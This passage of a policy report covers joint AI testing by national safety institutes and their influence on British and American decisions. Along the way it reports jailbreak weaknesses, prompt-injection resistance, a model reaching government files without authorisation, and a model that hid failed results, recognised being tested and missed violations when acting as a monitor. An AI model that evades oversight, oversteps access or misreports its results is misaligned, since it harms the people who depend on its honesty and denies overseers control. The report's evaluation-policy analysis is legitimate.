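| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet the Singaporean institute initially counted nearly three times as many wrong answers as the American one. The teams compared their code and records and traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write.

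The final British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The gap is then about two standard errors, close to the largest that chance would plausibly explain.

The larger gap in the reading test arose because the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher with the most careful instructions than with the least careful. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what an ordinary user might get. A minister who compared one country's score for one model with another country's score for a second could easily misjudge which model is more capable.

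### The second joint test

In its second test, first reported in February 2025, the Network examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The members translated up to 699 prompts into each of nine languages and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests, and native speakers at the institutes judged the responses. An institute with little computing power could therefore contribute just by supplying native speakers.

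In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the judges found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaks were the main weakness, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. But on privacy both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other. With only the English results, a Japanese official would have underestimated the problem with jailbreaks, and a British official would not have known that the models could protect privacy better than they did in English.

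An AI model also graded the responses. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 per cent of the responses in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, most often by passing a response that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. People also had trouble with some prompts, which Canada's institute found did not test for misuse in every country. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

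AISI also tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one of which France supplied. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks. This time the institutes agreed on their instructions to the model before they started. That saved them much of the work of reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

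The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites the exercise on languages in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safeguards can weaken outside English.

### The third joint test

The third test, from July 2025, covered agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of personal information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for a large closed model and 23 per cent for a smaller open one.

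These rates are hard to interpret because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's institute found that both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in their material better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

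The sample was small as well. The larger model passed 89 of the 156 tasks in English (57.1 per cent) and 74 in Farsi (47.4 per cent). If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eleven. The chapter on French gives the same model's English pass rate as 60 per cent, without explaining the difference. The two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, more often than in the test of conversations.

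AISI led the other part, on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models on 119 exercises and changed one setting at a time. The choice of exercises affected the success rate far more than the wording of the instructions or the removal of a tool. The testers also found faults in the exercises. In one, the instructions referred to a file as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of it. For one model, 40 per cent of failed attempts showed signs of trouble with the test environment.

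The report's list of key findings also mistakenly swaps the results for two models, as does the public summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The report's analysis shows that model E did worse when testers made its output more random, and that model F was hardly affected. The mistake did no harm because the models were anonymous, but nine national and European bodies missed it in review. In a report on named models, it could have led a buyer to choose the wrong settings.

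Some lessons also went out of date quickly. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped either model in 2025, but by spring 2026 AISI was allowing newer models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. The general advice to raise the limit until more tokens stop helping still holds.

The US institute helped lead the first of the three tests and contributed analysis to the second. It is not listed as a participant in the third, although the testers used code that CAISI had written.

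### What the members agree on

After the San Diego meeting, which CAISI hosted, the Network set out eight points of agreement. UK AISI published them in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network agreed that testers should decide in advance what a test is for, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use. They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, describe each test separately and state how uncertain the results are. They should also check records of the model's behaviour for faults, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

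Few scientists would object to any of this, but the joint tests had shown how easily competent teams fall short of it. The five questions left open were harder:

- whether a test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm
- what to measure first when time and money are short
- how much to publish about dangerous abilities
- how flexible a standard report form should be
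- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and not just the model

The network's members agreed on how to measure a model carefully before they agreed on how closely to link the measurements to specific dangers. That link matters most to a government, because a minister can do little with a score until somebody can say what harm the measured capability makes more likely.

In July 2026 the Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document. According to NAAIMES (2026), the document is for outside evaluators and builds on existing guidance, most notably NIST's. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the document as help for organisations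 that assess models for governments and businesses.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how three members separately addressed the open questions. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as weapons questions and jailbreaking methods. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised testers with limited resources to start by asking which decision the work will inform and what result would change it. The Network planned to work next on guidance on testing agents.

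CAISI has a large influence on these methods. NIST (2026) wrote that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that in the Network's discussions CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. These two aims could conflict over which countries' models to test, though they need not conflict over how to report a margin of error. If they did conflict, a joint finding would lose some of the neutrality that makes it valuable.

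### Agreements between two countries

Institutes have done their most sensitive joint work in pairs. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States provided for joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. The British and American institutes tested two unreleased models together that year, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI also announced partnerships with France's computer science institute, Inria, in February 2024 and with Canada's AI safety institute that spring.

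On 25 May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. Germany has no seat of its own in the Network, so the statement gave AISI a partner it could not reach directly there. In its summaries of the two documents, AISI does not mention shared access to models, which was part of the American agreement.

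Pairs of institutes suit confidential work because a developer has to trust only two governments with an unreleased model, and each government can check the other's security. Ten members with different secrecy laws would take longer to agree, and information could leak from more places. But countries outside the pair, such as Kenya, learn the results only when the pair shares them. Each new agreement also gives AISI more contacts, while the other members gain little unless they make similar agreements among themselves.

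### Speaking jointly about a model

The Network does not appear to have publicly issued a joint warning or assessment of a particular model to governments. Its second test came closest, since the report names Mistral Large and Gemma 2. But the report does not show which model got which score, and the Network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that any system was safe to release. The assessment of Kimi K3 compared a named model with the frontier, but only two members produced it.

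The Network has had occasions to make a joint statement. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, Business Standard reported. Australia had an institute, belonged to the Network and had a new agreement with AISI, but the Network does not seem to have issued a statement. A joint statement would have required the agreement of CAISI, and the US government did not want CAISI publishing reports on named American models.

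That month the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, a request it withdrew in October. The request also mattered to the other members, because they could hardly expect earlier access than Britain, which had the closest arrangement with the Americans.

AISI could still share what it already knew while the request was in force, and on 28 September it published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. But AISI can't warn Canada or Japan about a model it hasn't seen. An administration that wants to examine a model before its allies do may also want to influence who hears about the flaws. If so, the other members would learn of a dangerous ability only when Washington allowed it or when the model came out.

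Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. It has the expertise, and coordinating the Network in 2026 put it in a position to do so. But it needs American goodwill to get access to most frontier models, which limits how far it can press the United States for a joint finding. Burnham asked in September for "a single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Network has probably avoided that dispute by limiting itself to measurement.

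Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start. The whole Network could examine the next one the way AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3. Each member could test in its own languages, and the Network could publish the results under its own name.

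## Which decisions the institutes have influenced

An institute can fairly claim to have influenced a decision if its finding arrived first, the decision-maker cites it, and the decision would probably have been different without it. A company that fixes a flaw AISI reported may be acting on its own engineers' earlier discovery, and a minister may quote an institute in a speech she would have given anyway.

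Dates can rule influence out but can't establish it, since a finding that arrived in time may have gone unread.

A minister's citation of an institute's finding is much better evidence that the finding changed her decision if it embarrasses her than if it supports what she already wanted to say. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer first thinks it equally likely that the finding did or did not change her decision. If the finding suits her, she might cite it in 90 per cent of the cases where it changed her mind and 60 per cent of those where it did not. Her citation then moves the odds from 1:1 to 90:60, a probability of only 60 per cent. If the finding embarrasses her, she might still cite it in 90 per cent of the cases where it changed her mind, but in just 10 per cent of those where it did not. The odds would then be 90:10, a probability of 90 per cent.

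Whether an institute's finding changed a decision is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun the decision without the finding. It helps to ask what else was pushing the decision-maker the same way, and whether she had already ignored a similar finding. A finding can also change a decision without reversing it, for example if a warning goes out in April instead of June.

### Fixes by developers

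Developers probably act on the institutes' findings more often than anyone else does. Their system cards later list some of the flaws that the institutes reported to them. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The developers themselves credit AISI in these cards, even though each entry shows customers that outsiders got past the company's protections. The harm to the company is modest, because the entry also shows that it invites outsiders to test those protections.

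A developer that learns of a vulnerability can fix it, watch for people exploiting it, or accept the risk and say so. In a UK government press release welcoming AISI's Trends Report in December 2025, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the work with developers as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before systems are widely used. As a general description, this was too generous, because the Trends Report recorded a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards AISI had tested. AISI's help may have made attacks slower and harder without stopping them.

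Developers would presumably have found some of the flaws themselves, since they employ red teams and hire private testers. AISI probably contributes most where it has expertise that companies cannot hire, as with safeguards against biological weapons, and least on ordinary jailbreaks, which many people look for.

The roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI needed to break one kind of safeguard doesn't establish that its advice caused the improvement. AISI was advising the companies at the time, but they also had their own reasons to improve safeguards, including fear of bad publicity and of what more capable models might do. Separating these causes would require comparing companies that took AISI's advice with similar companies that did not, and AISI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

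One of the clearest examples is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, which OpenAI later described publicly. To attack ChatGPT Agent, CAISI had to combine two new flaws with a way past the product's other protections. Such an attack is easy to miss, so OpenAI might well not have found this one before an attacker did.

This example also weakens Transformer's comparison of the two institutes, because it shows that CAISI can find flaws that matter to a developer.

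There is much less evidence that an institute has changed a larger decision, such as whether or when to release a model. OpenAI had AISI's first results on GPT-6 Astra before it released the model in September 2026. AISI's more alarming result, on simulated supply-chain attacks, became public more than three weeks after the release, so it could have affected the launch only if OpenAI had seen it privately beforehand.

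No developer appears to have said publicly that a finding by AISI or CAISI made it postpone or cancel a release. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had delayed the release of a new model and would put off pretraining another by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* presents the decision as Anthropic's own and similar to recent delays at OpenAI.

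AISI's influence on developers also depends on access to their models, because it cannot tell a company about flaws in a model it has not seen. On 25 September ITPro reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month. OpenAI's cooperation had evidently resumed by November, when AISI told the prime minister how GPT-6.2 Astra had behaved in its tests.

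### The British response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI published its tests of the model six days later. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, sent British businesses an open letter dated 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require such rare expertise.

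The government announced the letter on 16 April in a press release, republished as WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The release cited AISI's recent analysis as evidence of how much more capable models such as Mythos were. It also mentioned a separate letter in the Financial Times, in which Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to raise their security baselines.

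The ministers' advice was fairly ordinary, and would have been just as useful to companies a year earlier, before anybody had heard of Mythos. According to the law firm Wiggin, they encouraged businesses to follow the NCSC's guidance and join its Early Warning Service, which alerts members to potential attacks. They ended by warning that the pace of technological change might test every institution in the country.

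AISI's finding was available in time, and the government cited it. But ministers might have spoken out without it, because Anthropic had already said it was keeping the model from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. The press release presents the letter as a response to the news that some new models might find weak defences at unprecedented speed, and a government with no testing institute would have had the same news.

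But such a government would have had to decide whether to repeat a company's claim about its own product to every business in the country. Companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, and ministers would have looked foolish if the company had exaggerated the danger. AISI had tested the model and could confirm much of the claim. It had also found the claim's limits, since the model had succeeded against a simulated network with no defenders. Those limits made basic security a sensible recommendation. AISI probably helped ministers write sooner and more confidently.

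The decision was also easy to influence. Ministers did not need strong evidence to send an open letter, which takes almost no money or effort and obliges nobody to act.

The finding is harder to trace after April. Transformer wrote in July that AISI feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the NCSC, but did not name a rule that had changed as a result. By the end of November, according to The Straits Times, the NCSC was advising Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier models. Either body could have relied on AISI's tests, and the NCSC had helped review the design of one. But the NCSC also receives reports of real attacks, which may have influenced it more.

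### The American export controls

The Trump administration intervened much more forcefully in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI has only a minor part in Transformer's detailed account of who made these decisions.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listened to, including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently had less influence than they did.

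Politico named seven officials who gave input when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. They were Bessent, Lutnick, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, three White House aides, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

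CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, so the results could have reached the officials in time. But none of those officials is known to have cited the results, and Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

One reason is that no law required anybody to consult CAISI. Another is that testing could resolve only part of the question. CAISI could report whether Mythos could break into a network, but whether a bank in London should be allowed to use Mythos also depended on how much the administration trusted Anthropic, what other companies wanted and how the controls would affect American exports.

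Fall was also in a weak position to press his case, since he had been in the job for only a couple of months and his predecessor had lasted four days. Fall's resignation in July left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

Politics also seems to have driven the reversal. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

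Some evidence suggests that CAISI played a larger role. Financial Express reported that Fall took part in the June talks with Anthropic about restoring access. If those talks covered what the company had to repair or monitor, the administration would have needed someone who understood the model, and CAISI was an obvious place to find one. CAISI also had a formal route for sharing its results with the people who run export controls, because the Commerce Department had told it in 2025 to work with the bureau that Kessler oversees. Kessler could have read those results before the decision without the public knowing.

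Transformer also reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was pursuing for AI models. That was a forecast, and Fall left the same month. Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and because it was arguing for a stronger CAISI, it had a reason to emphasise how little the existing one could do. Its account is still the more convincing, because it names the people who had influence and explains how they used it.

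Even less is known about CAISI's influence on decisions about GPT-5.6. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both the delay and the approval, and OpenAI's card for the model doesn't mention CAISI finding any flaws.

In April, the British ministers used AISI's result in a letter that threatened no company's business. The American decision affected a large company's revenue and its foreign customers, and powerful people fought over it. Technical findings may have the most influence when little else is at stake, though two cases are too few to establish that.

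### Legislation

By September 2026 AISI had been producing findings for almost three years, but the government's list of AI measures that month included no bill on frontier AI. The government usually gave the same reason a minister had given parliament in July 2025, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

Members of parliament had become less patient with this answer, as Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September about voluntary commitments showed. Later that month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

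Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted a treaty. He wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, asking for "a safety first approach" that would regulate superintelligence without banning innovation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* includes his letter and a response from a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced security institute in the world and that AISI worked closely with industry.

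This response uses AISI's existence to argue that the government is already doing enough, without mentioning anything AISI has found. It also doesn't answer the critics, who wanted to know who would make a company act when AISI found something dangerous. They had not complained about AISI's budget.

Ministers may have considered AISI's findings even though there is no bill. AISI can show that a model's safeguards fail, but ministers still have to decide whether to respond with a law for developers, better security in hospitals or more money for research. AISI has not publicly campaigned for legislation, and in October it said that its work on best practice was not an attempt to impose requirements.

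Ministers have been more willing to regulate the organisations that attackers might target. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would not require AI developers to follow AISI's advice. AISI's cyber tests support the case for the bill, but the government could have made that case from the attacks alone.

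The British government may have another reason not to regulate developers. AISI tests mostly American models, with the companies' permission, and the US government had interfered with its access that September. A British law that annoyed the companies or the White House might reduce that access. Ministers have not given this as a reason, and it would be awkward for them to do so.

Some of the companies now say they want to be regulated. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed that the US Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He argued that only the law could make every company comply. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb fixed costs that would burden the makers of small, specialised models.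 Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports both arguments and adds that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. Sacks's objection would apply to a British law too, though ministers could partly address it by limiting the law to the most capable models.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Sunday 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Burnham. He asked them to publish it, and Downing Street released it the next afternoon. That day Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and also wrote to it (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

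In the letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. These weaknesses become more serious as companies use AI to build AI, because the models may improve faster while people become less able to monitor them. According to Reuters, the directors judged that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

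The directors used company figures to show how far automation had gone. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Nobody has independently audited either figure. OpenAI's comparison shows how heavily its researchers use AI but doesn't measure how much good research the AI does.

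The letter also contained results from AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal's summary, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being examined in 85 per cent of runs. It also missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could see the chain of thought. If the summary is accurate, seeing the chain of thought made the model a worse reviewer, perhaps because the written reasoning made bad behaviour sound acceptable.

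Such a result matters because developers typically use one frontier model to watch another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, explained this practice and reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Outsiders therefore got much of the supporting evidence two days after the prime minister acted on the conclusion.

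Neither Faisal nor Reuters mentions a request in the letter for a particular law, budget or pause. The passages they quote are warnings and test results, which left Burnham to decide how to respond.

Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four guardrails that he wants other governments to adopt. He wants people to be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, developers to be open about the risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI to serve the public good. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

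AISI now also has to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He asked the companies to be transparent and to let AISI evaluate their models, but did not announce any requirement that they do so.

Some of what the government announced that day had causes other than the letter. The £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, presumably including the £120 million promised to AISI, was already in the October budget. AISI's earlier findings may have helped to secure that money, but the letter came too late to do so. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of departments' cyber defences because of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

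Burnham was also already engaged with the subject when the letter arrived. He had called for global principles and standards in September, and he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A cabinet committee and a G20 programme usually take more than a day to plan, so he had probably started on them before he received it. His office referred to conversations with AISI "over recent days", so the letter probably repeated what AISI's directors had already told him. If AISI changed his mind, it most likely did so in those conversations.

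Burnham cited the institute explicitly. He read its conclusion to the committee and had the letter published. But the conclusion supported what he wanted to propose, so he had little to lose by citing it.

Several other things influenced him in the same direction. He told the committee that AI tools had enabled the attack on the department, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called publicly for limits on AI that same Monday, and Burnham already knew Amodei's views from their conversation. AISI had published a paper in May on how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, but it does not appear to have led Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to announce anything comparable.

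Still, these pressures do not explain the whole response. The attack on the department justified better cyber defences, but hardly a worldwide agreement on keeping AI under human control. The company chiefs gave a reason to seek one, but if the prime minister had relied on their word, critics could have objected that the chiefs were advertising their products or asking for rules that suited them. AISI let Burnham make the same argument on the authority of his own officials. It probably had more influence on the subject and firmness of his response than on his decision to respond.

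AISI's conclusion lost some of its uncertainty as others repeated it. Burnham kept the directors' words "highly uncertain" when he addressed the committee. His office wrote in its press release that the world "could be approaching" such a moment, but also quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) weakened "highly uncertain" to "not certain", and IBTimes UK applied the uncertainty to the pace of progress instead. Someone who read only the news could think AISI was more confident than it was.

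Hassabis endorsed the call for a global pact and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". By 2 December no other government appeared to have signed up. The United States will be hard to persuade, because Donald Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The guardrail on human control also requires that AI do what people want, and according to AISI's letter, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Governments can agree on the goal, but they need researchers to find out how to achieve it. The October money for testing may therefore do more for that guardrail than signing an agreement at a summit.

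### Influence without a record

Even if an institute had a lot of influence, much of it would leave no public trace. While Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser, she could tell him about a result in conversation, and nobody outside the room would know what he did with it. In May 2026 she told the New York Times, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried, that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond. This suggests she didn't think her advice was producing decisions quickly enough.

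Successful warnings are especially hard to see. If a developer fixes a flaw before release, the attack that would have exploited it never happens, and the developer may never mention the flaw. A minister who acts on classified advice may have to give the public a different reason.

Because so little is documented, outsiders depend on what the institutes and ministers choose to tell them, and both have reasons to exaggerate the institutes' influence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to justify its budget and recruit people who could earn more elsewhere, and ministers can point to its budget or expertise when asked what they are doing about AI. AISI describes itself as a startup inside government, and says that it works with leading companies to improve their safety and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. These statements are probably true, but AISI could do all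 of this without changing any decisions.

Companies also have a motive to overstate the institutes' influence. An outside test reported in a system card reassures customers, so a developer may praise an institute's findings even when they made little difference to the product.

Some people have a motive to understate an institute's influence. A minister may prefer to present a decision as her own idea, and a company may prefer to credit its engineers. The White House showed little interest in crediting CAISI publicly, and it stopped the center's reports on named models in the same month that it restricted Mythos and Fable. AISI publishes far more than CAISI, so the public record may exaggerate how much more influential AISI is.

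Better records would answer some of these questions. An institute could log when it reported each serious finding, who received it and which decision was pending, then publish the log a year or two later without the sensitive details. For the open letter of April 2026, such a log would show whether Kendall and Jarvis had started drafting before AISI's results reached them, though not what they would have written without those results. A parliamentary committee could, without any change in the law, ask AISI to keep one.

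| Finding | Decision | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Developers' changes to safeguards | Fairly strong that developers used the findings; incomplete on which flaws they fixed |
| CAISI's flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's work on the flaws | Strong; OpenAI described the episode itself |
| AISI's and CAISI's tests before release | Whether and when to release a model | None public |
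| AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ministers' open letter to businesses, 15 April 2026 | Moderate; the government cited the tests, but Anthropic's own warning might have been enough |
| CAISI's test of Anthropic's model, June 2026 | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Weak; the test came first, but no official is known to have cited it |
| Any CAISI findings on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Delay and later approval of the model | Very weak; no finding is public |
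| AISI's findings, November 2023 to September 2026 | No British bill on frontier AI | None that findings shaped the choice; the government cited AISI's resources instead |
| AISI's letter and briefings, November 2026 | Burnham's guardrails and cabinet committee | Moderate; he quoted AISI at length, but several other pressures coincided |
| AISI's letter, 29 November 2026 | £500 million for testing and cyber defence | None; the budget came first |
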